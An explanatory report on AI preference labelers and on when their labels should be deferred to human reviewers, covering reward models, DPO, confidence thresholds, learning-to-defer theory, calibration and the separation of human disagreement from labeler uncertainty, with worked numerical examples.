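# When AI preference labelers should defer to humans, and whether their confidence stays calibrated

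## How AI preference labels are produced and passed to people

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt was judged better. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair. For example, a user asks how to treat a mild burn, a language model writes two answers, and somebody picks the better one. Chatbot developers collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to train models. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can choose between two answers, and a model can learn from enough of those choices. Developers also use preference labels to rank finished models against each other.

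Paid workers produced most preference labels at first. Language models now produce many of them, and a model used this way is called an AI labeler, or an "LLM judge" in much of the literature. AI labelers are cheap and fast but sometimes wrong, so a common proposal is to accept a label when the labeler is confident and pass the remaining pairs to people. Passing a pair to people is called deferral.

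### How a label trains a model

The model that developers train on the labels is the policy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two ways of training it. One goes through a reward model, a separate model that gives any single response a score. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the standard formula for it, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r of two responses into the probability that a labeler prefers A to B:

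P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the responses labelers chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. When people supply the labels, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

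The other way, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, set it out as follows. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as a reference. For each pair they work out how much more likely the policy now makes the chosen response than the frozen copy does, and then the same for the rejected response. The difference between the two, on a logarithmic scale, is

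Δ = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

and training minimizes −log σ(βΔ), which means pushing Δ up. The constant β controls how far the policy may drift from the frozen copy.

Neither formula has a term for who made the label or how sure they were. A wrong label enters the calculation the same way as a correct one, but with the worse response marked as the better one.

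### Why developers turned to AI labels

AI labels are used largely because they are cheaper than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labeled pair costs about $1.30 in annotator labor alone. A synthetic pair cost them about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarization, including generating the conversation, both responses and the preference label.

The method predates those prices. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model decide which response was less harmful. They showed the model a conversation, two responses marked A and B, and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. They then read off the probabilities the model assigned to A and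 B. Their training data combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. For harmlessness, people contributed the principles and a few worked examples, but no labels. Part of the appeal was speed, since developers who changed their minds about the objective would not have to collect new human labels.

Bai and colleagues got much better results when they trained on the labeler's raw probabilities instead of rounding each one to 0 or 100 percent. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When they had the labeler write out its reasoning first, its apparent confidence rose sharply, with probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, because the reasoning had usually named a winner already. They ended up forcing those probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent.

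Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human preference labels directly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) performed about as well as RLHF on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They also tried a version without a reward model, in which a language model assigns the rewards during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change from RLHF to RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI does. The concern is then how closely the AI's probability matches the human's.

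AI labels are now a common part of preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a DPO set of about 260,000 pairs for the version that answers without long reasoning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs. Another 125,000 had no judge. A large model wrote the chosen response and a small model wrote the rejected one, and the developers assumed that the large model did better. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. In the later reinforcement-learning stage, a different model, Qwen3 32B, scores open-ended chat answers from 0 to 1, and that score is the reward.

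The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recipe for a Japanese family of models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scores several responses to each prompt from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Anthropic still uses principles, and Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses its new constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as post-trained toward the values in that document.

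Both the Olmo and the LLM-jp recipes favor pairs in which one response is clearly better. When the Olmo team upgraded the judge and the models writing the responses, the results did not improve, apparently because both responses in a pair were now too good to differ much. The team had to add weak models and use the worst response as the rejected one. Choosing such pairs avoids close calls, whereas deferral is for developers who want to keep close calls and label them correctly.

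### One pair through the routing loop

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a simple rule for when an AI labeler should defer. The labeler produces a verdict on a pair of responses and a confidence score from 0 to 1, which should express how likely the verdict is to match the human one. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the labeler withholds it and the pair goes to a stronger model, or, in the version this report considers, to a person.

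For the question about the burn, one answer recommends cool running water and a clean dressing, and the other recommends butter. The AI labeler picks the first with a confidence of 0.95. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the label is accepted and the pair enters the training set without human review. The next prompt asks for a short verse for a colleague's retirement card. The labeler prefers the second verse, but its confidence is 0.5, no better than chance, so the pair goes to one reviewer, or to several whose majority decides. They prefer the first verse, and their label replaces the labeler's in the training set. Training then uses this mix of AI and human labels, by either of the two routes above. The updated policy writes new responses, which form new pairs for the labeler.

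In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used this kind of loop for a related task, checking whether single sentences written by an AI are accurate. They sampled their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of samples that agreed with that verdict. With the threshold at 0.62, 280 of 1,918 sentences went to people. Other ways of getting a score, such as asking the model to state one, differ a good deal in quality.

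### Ten thousand pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the AI labeler uses only four confidence scores. A label counts as correct if it matches the human majority verdict. The standard is a majority because individuals disagree. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers labeled the same 50 comparisons of summaries and agreed on only 60% of them.

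| Confidence score | Pairs | Where the pair goes | Wrong AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,500 | accepted | 175 |
| 0.85 | 3,500 | accepted | 525 |
| 0.70 | 1,500 | deferred to people | 450 |
| 0.50 | 1,500 | deferred to people | 750 |

Coverage is the share of pairs on which the developer accepts the AI label, here 7,000 of 10,000, or 70%. The disagreement rate is the share of accepted labels that differ from the human majority verdict, here 700 (175 plus 525) of 7,000, or 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut the disagreement rate to 5% but leave people with 6,500 pairs to judge instead of 3,000. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does, what a reviewer costs, and whether the reviewer would do better than the labeler.

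The labeler in the table is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 95% of its labels with a score of 0.95 are right, as are 70% of those with a score of 0.70. Calibration lets a developer calculate the disagreement rate from the scores without asking anyone. Suppose instead that the labeler gives the same scores to the same pairs, but one in five of its accepted labels is wrong. The training set now contains 1,400 wrong labels, rather than the 700 expected from the scores. Nothing in the loop reveals the difference, because coverage is still 70% and the same 3,000 pairs still go to reviewers. This case is plausible, since Jung and colleagues found that the usual confidence scores overstate agreement with people even for a strong judge like GPT-4-turbo.

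For deferral to work, the scores have to be lower on the pairs that the labeler gets wrong, as well as being calibrated. The labeler in the table is right on 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs. If it gave every pair a score of 0.81, it would be calibrated, but the developer would accept all 10,000 labels, including 1,900 errors.

### What a human label is for

The obvious use of a human label is to correct a wrong AI label. In the example, reviewers who always match the human majority would fix the 1,200 wrong labels among the deferred pairs, reducing the number of wrong labels in the training set from 1,900 to 700. A human label corrects nothing when the AI labeler was already right, so it makes sense to send reviewers the kinds of pairs that the AI labeler most often gets wrong.

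People also label pairs to measure how often the AI labeler errs. For this purpose, a human label that confirms the AI's verdict is as useful as one that overturns it, because both go into the count. The measured error rate depends on which pairs people check. In the example, reviewers find the labeler wrong on 1,200 of 3,000 deferred pairs, or 40%, while its error rate is 10% on accepted pairs and 19% over all pairs. The reviewers would have found the same 40% if twice as many accepted labels had been wrong, so measuring errors among accepted labels requires people to check some of those too. Researchers who build test sets do this routinely. For *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a panel of AI judges scored the candidates, and two people then independently judged a sample of the resulting pairs, spread across the different types.

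The remaining purpose is to decide what counts as better. An AI labeler applies a standard that it gets from its training and the instructions in its prompt, and it can consistently apply the wrong one. For example, *Olmo 3* notes that AI judges like the one it used tend to prefer longer responses. In a fifth of its GPT-judged pairs, the chosen response was longer by 538 tokens (word fragments) or more. The wordier models scored higher on some mathematics benchmarks, but team members who read the outputs almost uniformly preferred the shorter, more direct model. The team chose usability over the benchmark scores and capped the difference in length at 100 tokens for chat pairs. This was a decision about the pairs as a whole, and the judge's confidence on any given pair had no bearing on it.

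Some projects use separate human labels for separate purposes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, passes on the human standard by finding human-labeled pairs similar to the one being labeled and showing them to the AI labelers as examples. It reserves another set of human labels for checking the results. Xu and colleagues combine these purposes in one procedure. An AI labels everything, a reward model trained on those labels picks out the suspicious ones, and people correct them. People also check a small sample of the labels that look safest, and if they disagree with too many, the principles in the labeler's prompt are rewritten.

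That last check covers under 0.1% of the data, or at most nine of the 10,000 pairs in the example. With a disagreement rate of 10%, there is a nearly 40% chance that none of the nine would show a disagreement. The check would catch a labeler that had badly misunderstood the task, but it is too small to distinguish a disagreement rate of 10% from one of 20%.

Simple deferral by confidence has no such check. People see the 3,000 pairs the labeler was unsure about and none of the 7,000 it was sure about. Is seeing those 3,000 enough to correct the labeler's mistakes, know how many it makes, and let people decide what counts as better?

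## When a human label is worth asking for

The routing loop sends people the pairs on which the AI labeler is least confident. On some of those pairs a reviewer would do no better than the labeler, while an expert would do much better on some pairs where the labeler is confident. A human label is worth asking for when it is more likely to be right than the AI label, by enough to justify the cost of asking. The theory of deferral turns this into a rule and shows when a plain confidence threshold leads to the same choices.

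### Abstaining below a fixed confidence

The oldest rule of this kind leaves out the person who takes over. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decline some cases in order to make fewer errors. The cost model behind it, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates, puts one price on a wrong answer and another on declining. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c:

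abstain if P(AI right | x) < 1 − c

Here x is everything the system can observe about the case, which for an AI labeler means the prompt and the two responses. A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so abstaining is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5. The threshold of 0.8 in the example of 10,000 pairs corresponds to c = 0.2. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs $1.30. At that price, a threshold of 0.8 suits a developer who would pay $6.50 to avoid one wrong label.

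Chow's rule assumes true probabilities, but a real system has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Chow's cost c is also the same for every case. When abstaining means asking a person, a constant cost implies that the person is equally reliable on every case. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes the fixed cost as a stand-in for an expert of known accuracy. If reviewers were never wrong, c would simply be their fee, and a fee of 0.2 would give the threshold of 0.8. If they charged the same fee but were right on only 90% of pairs of every kind, c would rise to 0.3 and the threshold would drop to 0.7, because some of their labels would be wrong too.

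### Two pairs

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped the assumption that the person is equally reliable on every case and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but often misses the kind without pigment. An abstaining model would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to abstention when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

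The best rule for the general case compares the two directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived it for a person who costs nothing to ask. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a fixed cost c:

defer if P(human right | x) − c > P(AI right | x)

Suppose preference pair A has two slogans for a bakery, and pair B has two answers about whether two drugs are safe to combine. A general reviewer would judge A, and a medical expert would judge B.

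| Pair | P(AI right) | P(human right) | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slogans | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B, drug question | 0.85 | 0.97 | +0.12 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the AI's confidence defers A and accepts B, when it should do the reverse. The threshold gives an expected 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 wrong labels from the two pairs. Accepting both AI labels gives 0.55, so the threshold does worse than never asking a human. Deferring only B gives 0.43 and, like the threshold, uses one human label.

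Deferring B but not A requires knowing how good the human would be on each. Moving the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold high enough to defer B also defers A. Better calibration doesn't help either, because the AI's probabilities in the table are already exactly right.

The gain on B also limits how much the expert can charge. The cost c is a fraction of the harm done by one wrong label, so asking is worthwhile only if the fee is less than 12% of that harm. At $1.30 per label, a wrong label must do more than about $11 of harm to justify asking. If a medical expert charges $30, the harm must exceed $250.

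Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, point out that a person can outperform the best possible predictor only by having information the predictor lacks, such as what a doctor learns from treating a patient for years. A real AI labeler isn't the best possible predictor, even when it is calibrated, so an expert may also beat it by reading the same text better. As AI labelers improve, any advantage in reading the text will shrink, but one that comes from knowing something the text leaves out will remain.

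### When a confidence threshold is enough

Many real systems do well with a simple confidence threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied why in cascades, where a cheap model answers first and passes some inputs to a more expensive one. Their analysis applies equally when a person replaces the second model.

One rule is to defer an input to the second decision-maker when the probability that the first model is right falls below a threshold. This rule is provably optimal if ranking inputs by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by the first model's lead, which is that probability minus the probability that the second decision-maker is right. No other rule that defers the same share of inputs is then more accurate.

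So people can be less accurate on harder pairs, as long as the AI's accuracy falls faster. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 0.95 on the easiest pairs to 0.50 on the hardest, while the reviewers' accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.80. The gain from asking then grows from 0.02 to 0.30, and the pairs the AI is least confident about are the right ones to send to reviewers. Between pairs B and A, by contrast, the AI's accuracy drops by 0.25 and the human's by 0.42.

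The condition also requires people to be equally accurate on pairs where the AI is equally accurate. It fails if the AI is right with probability 0.70 on both a drug question and a slogan, but people are much better at one of them. It always holds if people are equally accurate on every pair, as in Chow's case.

A threshold can make the accepted labels more accurate and still send people the wrong pairs. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) finds that each increase in a threshold makes the accepted decisions more accurate if no band of scores contains a larger share of right decisions than the scores above it. Pairs A and B meet this condition. The threshold of 0.8 raises the accuracy of the accepted labels from 0.725, the average over both pairs, to 0.85. A developer who checked only accepted labels would see this improvement and miss the extra errors on A.

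Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three ways for the condition to fail, using image classifiers for both decision-makers. In one, the first model had learned all the categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, while the second specialized in dogs, having trained on every dog picture but only 4% or 2% of the others. The confidence threshold kept sending the second model pictures of other things. Rules that accounted for the second model's strengths sent it mostly dog pictures and were more accurate. When the second model had trained on all the images, these rules were only slightly more accurate than the threshold.

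Noisy labels caused another failure. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, but the first model passed their images to the second because its confidence was low, which used up the deferral budget. A preference pair that splits human opinion evenly poses a similar problem, since one more person's opinion predicts the majority no better than a coin toss.

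The third failure came from a change in how common the classes were. Both models were trained on data in which some classes were rare, then tested on data in which all classes were equally common. The second model did better on the rare classes, but the threshold did not reflect that.

To avoid these failures without running the second model on every input, the researchers trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output probabilities alone, where the second model would be right and the first wrong. This beat the threshold in all three settings, but when the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict and one version of the network overfitted. If nothing observable predicts where the second decision-maker errs, the best available estimate of its chance of error is a constant, and the learned rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

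### Learning the rule from examples

A developer doesn't know P(human right | x) in advance and has to learn it from examples. Each example needs the input x, the correct answer and the human's own verdict. Mozannar and Sontag use such examples to train a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides who answers. The joint loss counts an error for whoever gave the final answer:

loss = 1 if the AI answers and is wrong
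loss = 1 if the human answers and is wrong, plus c whenever the human answers
loss = 0 otherwise

This loss is hard to minimize directly. Training makes small changes to a model and keeps those that reduce the loss, but a small change usually leaves this loss the same unless it flips a decision, which makes the loss jump. Cao and colleagues note that finding the minimum is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

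Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a preference pair, the model produces three scores, for "the first is better", "the second is better" and "defer". The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With no cost of asking, the loss on one example is

−log(share of the correct answer) − [human right] × log(share of "defer")

where the bracket is 1 if the human got this example right and 0 if not. The first term raises the share of the correct answer. The second raises the share of "defer", but only on examples that the human judged correctly.

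At the minimum, the three shares are proportional to the probabilities that the first response is better, that the second is better, and that the human is right. For pair B these are 0.85, 0.15 and 0.97. Dividing by their sum, 1.97, gives shares of 0.43, 0.08 and 0.49, so "defer" has the largest share. For pair A, the shares are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so the AI's answer has the largest share. Both decisions match the optimal rule.

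A surrogate with this property is consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the original loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Some plausible surrogates are not consistent. Mozannar and Sontag showed this for the loss of Madras and colleagues when it is extended to more than two classes. In an image test, a system they trained with this loss never learned to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images shrank toward zero while the human's stayed the same, so answering always looked better than deferring.

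Consistency guarantees less in practice because real models are limited. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* reports that consistent surrogates can fail to find a good solution even when a simple linear classifier and deferral rule would make no errors.

 

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses a different standard, realizable consistency, which requires that minimizing the surrogate yield a zero-loss model whenever the available models include one. It gives losses that meet both standards when deferral carries only a fixed penalty. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes others that do so with several experts.

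Most evidence of practical gains comes from simulated people. In one of their more realistic tests, Mozannar and Sontag drew a simulated reviewer's answers from real annotations of small images. This reviewer was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Their best system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for a rule that compared separately trained estimates of AI and human accuracy. But it also used more human work, sending 48% of the images to the reviewer, compared with 21% for the rule.

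### Estimating how often the human is right

If asking a human has a cost, the rule has to subtract it from P(human right | x), so it needs a usable estimate of that probability. Mozannar and Sontag's system estimates it as s / (1 − s), where s is the share of "defer". For pair B, s is 0.492 and the estimate is 0.97, which is correct. But if training leaves s a little too high, at 0.55, the estimate becomes 1.22, which can't be a probability because it is above 1.

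Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the image classes and guessed on the rest. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

Their repair replaces three competing shares with three separate yes-or-no questions: is the first response better, is the second better, and is the human right? Each score passes through the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model, so every estimate stays between 0 and 1. The new loss is also consistent. The expert's estimated accuracy differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the earlier method when its estimates above 1 were lowered to 1.

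Cao and colleagues later traced the fault to how the earlier loss treats "defer", rather than to softmax itself. The loss treats it as interchangeable with the ordinary answers, but their probabilities must add up to 1, while the human's accuracy is a separate quantity. A softmax over the answers alone, with a separate estimate of the human's accuracy, also solves the problem.

Changing the loss function can't give the system information it never observes. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rejector has to be calibrated finely enough to identify where the human is more accurate and where the AI is. Suppose a medical expert is right on 97% of one half of the drug questions and 73% of the other half, because of clinical experience that is not reflected in the question text. The rejector can only learn the expert's average accuracy, 85%, which equals the AI's, so it never asks the expert,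 even though asking would help on half of the questions.

The required examples are also scarce. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that learning to defer needs a human verdict on every training case, while a working system collects verdicts only on the cases it defers. Their example is fraud detection, where analysts review the purchases the model is unsure about. A preference-labeling loop with a threshold has the same gap. Without human verdicts on pairs like B, no one can tell from its records that the expert would have done better on them.

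Some recent systems therefore count what they can learn from a human label as part of its value. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on labeling e-commerce data, treats human review as a way both to abstain and to acquire labels. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns its deferral rule while running, using human labels that it receives only for deferred questions and only after a wait in the experts' queue. For pair B, asking a human could be worth a fee slightly above 0.12 if the answer improves decisions about later medical pairs.

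Leitão and colleagues also object to training the classifier and the rejector together. The classifier can then fail to learn the cases that will be passed to reviewers, which makes it useless on those cases if no reviewers are available. Developers who use another company's model as their labeler avoid this problem because they can't retrain the labeler and train only the deferral rule.

### Do preference labels fit the theory?

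The theory assumes that every case has a correct answer. For preference labels, the nearest thing is the human majority verdict, so a reviewer's accuracy measures how often they agree with other people. The 0.55 on pair A may therefore reflect differing tastes in slogans rather than careless reviewers. Such pairs may be common. *JudgeProfile* (2026) selected 11,524 of 50,013 pairs (23%) because a panel of 21 AI judges disagreed on them, although disagreement among models is only indirect evidence about people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* already gives its AI labelers a description of how objective and how controversial each pair is. A deferral rule could use the same description to help predict whether a reviewer's verdict would settle the label.

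Measuring a reviewer's accuracy against a majority that includes their own vote can also overstate it. Suppose opinion on a pair is evenly split and three reviewers vote. Each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because the other two both vote the opposite way only a quarter of the time. A developer would record 75% accuracy for people who can do no better than 50%. Comparing each reviewer with a majority of other people avoids this problem. Leitão and colleagues make the general point that learning to defer needs correct answers that don't depend on the humans being evaluated.

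Developers seldom know human accuracy in advance and often have only the agreement between reviewers to estimate it from. *Aligning Agents via Planning* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, between two annotators who judged 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests. If both verdicts were equally common, the annotators agreed on 93% of the pairs. If they were also equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was right about 96% of the time. But two people who misread the instructions in the same way would agree just as often. Accuracy can also change with the type of pair and with what reviewers see alongside it.

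The simple rule also counts every wrong label as equally harmful. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss lets the cost depend on the case, and a developer can do the same by giving each pair a weight w:

defer if w × [P(human right | x) − P(AI right | x)] > c

With c = 0.2 and a weight of 1, pair B stays with the AI, because the gain of 0.12 is less than c. If a wrong label on a drug question does ten times as much harm as an ordinary wrong label, the weighted gain is 1.2 and the expert is well worth asking. Low-confidence pairs may deserve low weights, because choosing the wrong response does little harm when the two are about equally good. A confidence threshold sends reviewers many such pairs.

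It can also matter which groups the errors affect, and adding a fairer reviewer can make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language, and compared how often the system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap between the two groups was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer. For a system that deferred by comparing their confidence, the gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's.

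### Asking for information, or giving the expert advice

In the methods discussed so far, either the AI or the human decides each pair. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove that this restriction can reduce accuracy. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct. The model sees one fact and the expert sees the other, so each is right half the time, and no way of dividing the cases between them does better. If the expert tells the model the missing fact, accuracy rises to 100%.

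Their alternative, learning to ask, trains a second model that takes the expert's input as well as the original case. The input can be a verdict, a test result or a written note. If the budget allows questions on 10% of cases, the best rule is to ask about the 10% where the expert's input reduces expected loss most, leaving out any where it doesn't reduce the loss. For pair B, the expert might note that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and the labeler would then judge the answers again.

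Information can also go to the expert. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, have the system choose an expert and a source of advice together, before it sees the advice. The best choice has the lowest expected loss after adding both fees. With invented figures for pair B, the comparison might look like this:

| Who decides pair B | P(right) | Fees | P(right) minus fees |
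|---|---|---|---|
| AI labeler | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| General reviewer | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| General reviewer with a drug guideline | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Medical expert | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Medical expert with a drug guideline | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

The guideline changes the best choice from the medical expert to a cheaper reviewer, even though that reviewer is less accurate than the AI when working unaided.

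Training such a system raises the problem of consistency again. An obvious surrogate multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, and Montreuil and colleagues prove that it can lead the system to choose the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's total cost is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. One version of the surrogate scores each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are the costs without and with advice, and lower scores are better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system chooses the second. The first expert's high cost with advice worsens its score, even though the system would never request that advice.

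Montreuil and colleagues designed a consistent loss that avoids this and tested it on checking factual claims, with retrieved passages as the advice. At one fee level, its average cost was 0.576, slightly lower than the 0.584 for a simpler consistent loss. All the experts in this test were language models, which developers can run on every training example, with and without each passage. Collecting the same data from people would mean paying reviewers to judge pairs under each kind of advice, and a reviewer who has already judged a pair can't judge it afresh after seeing the guideline.

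## Human disagreement and labeler ignorance

An AI labeler may have low confidence because people are split over which response is better, or because it can't tell which one they prefer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that the terms come from *alea*, Latin for a die, and *episteme*, Greek for knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. The distinction matters for deferral because more human labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

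### Two pairs with the same score

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and one response is funny while the other is sentimental. People split 50/50 on which they prefer, and the labeler predicts this correctly. Another user asks a question in a regional dialect, and 95% of its speakers prefer the first answer, but the labeler understands the dialect too poorly to choose.

| Pair | How people split | Labeler's confidence | Chance that one reviewer sides with the majority |
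|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Dialect | 95/5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Any threshold above 0.5 defers both pairs. A reviewer who speaks the dialect will almost always supply the right label for the dialect pair, but a reviewer's label for the toast pair will be right only half the time. In the example of 10,000 pairs, 1,500 had a confidence of 0.5. If half of those were like the toast pair and half like the dialect pair, sending each to one reviewer would leave about 410 wrong labels. Sending only the dialect pairs would leave the same number of wrong labels with half as many reviews.

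*JUCAL* (2026) points out that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink when someone reformulates the problem, for example by measuring something new, so a split isn't always permanent. If the prompt mentioned that the couple hate sentimental speeches, most people would choose the funny toast.

Disagreement among people also complicates measuring calibration against the human majority. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) consider a model that predicts exactly how people split on every item. When people divide 60/40, its confidence is 0.6, but its verdict always matches the majority, so it scores as badly underconfident on the usual measure. They tested this on part of ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020).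 The perfect predictor had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. A standard correction cut the ordinary model's error to 0.03 but barely improved its predictions of how people split. A labeler can therefore look well calibrated without being able to tell a pair people disagree about from one it doesn't understand.

### Separating the two

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to separate human disagreement from labeler ignorance using only the labeler's outputs and the human labels already collected. The method treats the true split among people as unknown and assigns a probability to each possible split, using a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution is centered on the labeler's prediction, and a trust parameter, λ, sets how closely it clusters around that center.

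Trust is counted in pseudo-labels, so a λ of 5 means that the prediction carries as much weight as five human labels. Real labels are then simply added:

estimated share for the first response = (λ × predicted share + human votes for it) / (λ + all human votes)

A regression estimates λ for each item from features such as its similarity to items that people have already labeled. It learns only how much to trust the labeler's prediction and does not change the prediction itself.

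Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. For two responses it is 1 bit when the next person is equally likely to choose either, and 0 when the choice is certain. The total divides exactly into two terms:

entropy of the estimated split = expected entropy of the true split + information the next label gives about the true split

The expected entropy of the true split is the aleatoric part, and the information from the next label is the epistemic part. Suppose λ is 20 for the toast pair and 2 for the dialect pair, and neither has any human labels yet:

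| Pair | Trust λ | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Dialect | 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Suppose eight people judge each pair. If all eight prefer the first dialect answer, its estimated share rises to 0.9 and the total entropy falls to 0.47. If they split 4–4 on the toast pair, the total stays at 1. Lail also gives a formula for how much one more label should reduce the squared error of the estimate. Before anyone has voted, the expected reduction is 49 times as large for the dialect pair as for the toast pair.

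Some researchers doubt that such a separation works in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric estimates did. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar data better than epistemic ones, though this is supposed to be an epistemic task. Lail's method assumes a particular form of belief, which is why its two terms add up exactly. If the regression misestimates λ, the division between the terms will be wrong too.

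### Dice and sentence pairs

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would come out, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the description gave no information about the bias, the model's average confidence was 90.9, although its predictions were off by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the description said only that the die was weighted, the error was nearly the same, 0.54, but confidence dropped to 0.4. With the most informative descriptions, the error was 0.007 and confidence was only 14.8. The 90.9 may reflect confidence that an even split was the best guess for an unknown die, which doesn't make the prediction reliable.

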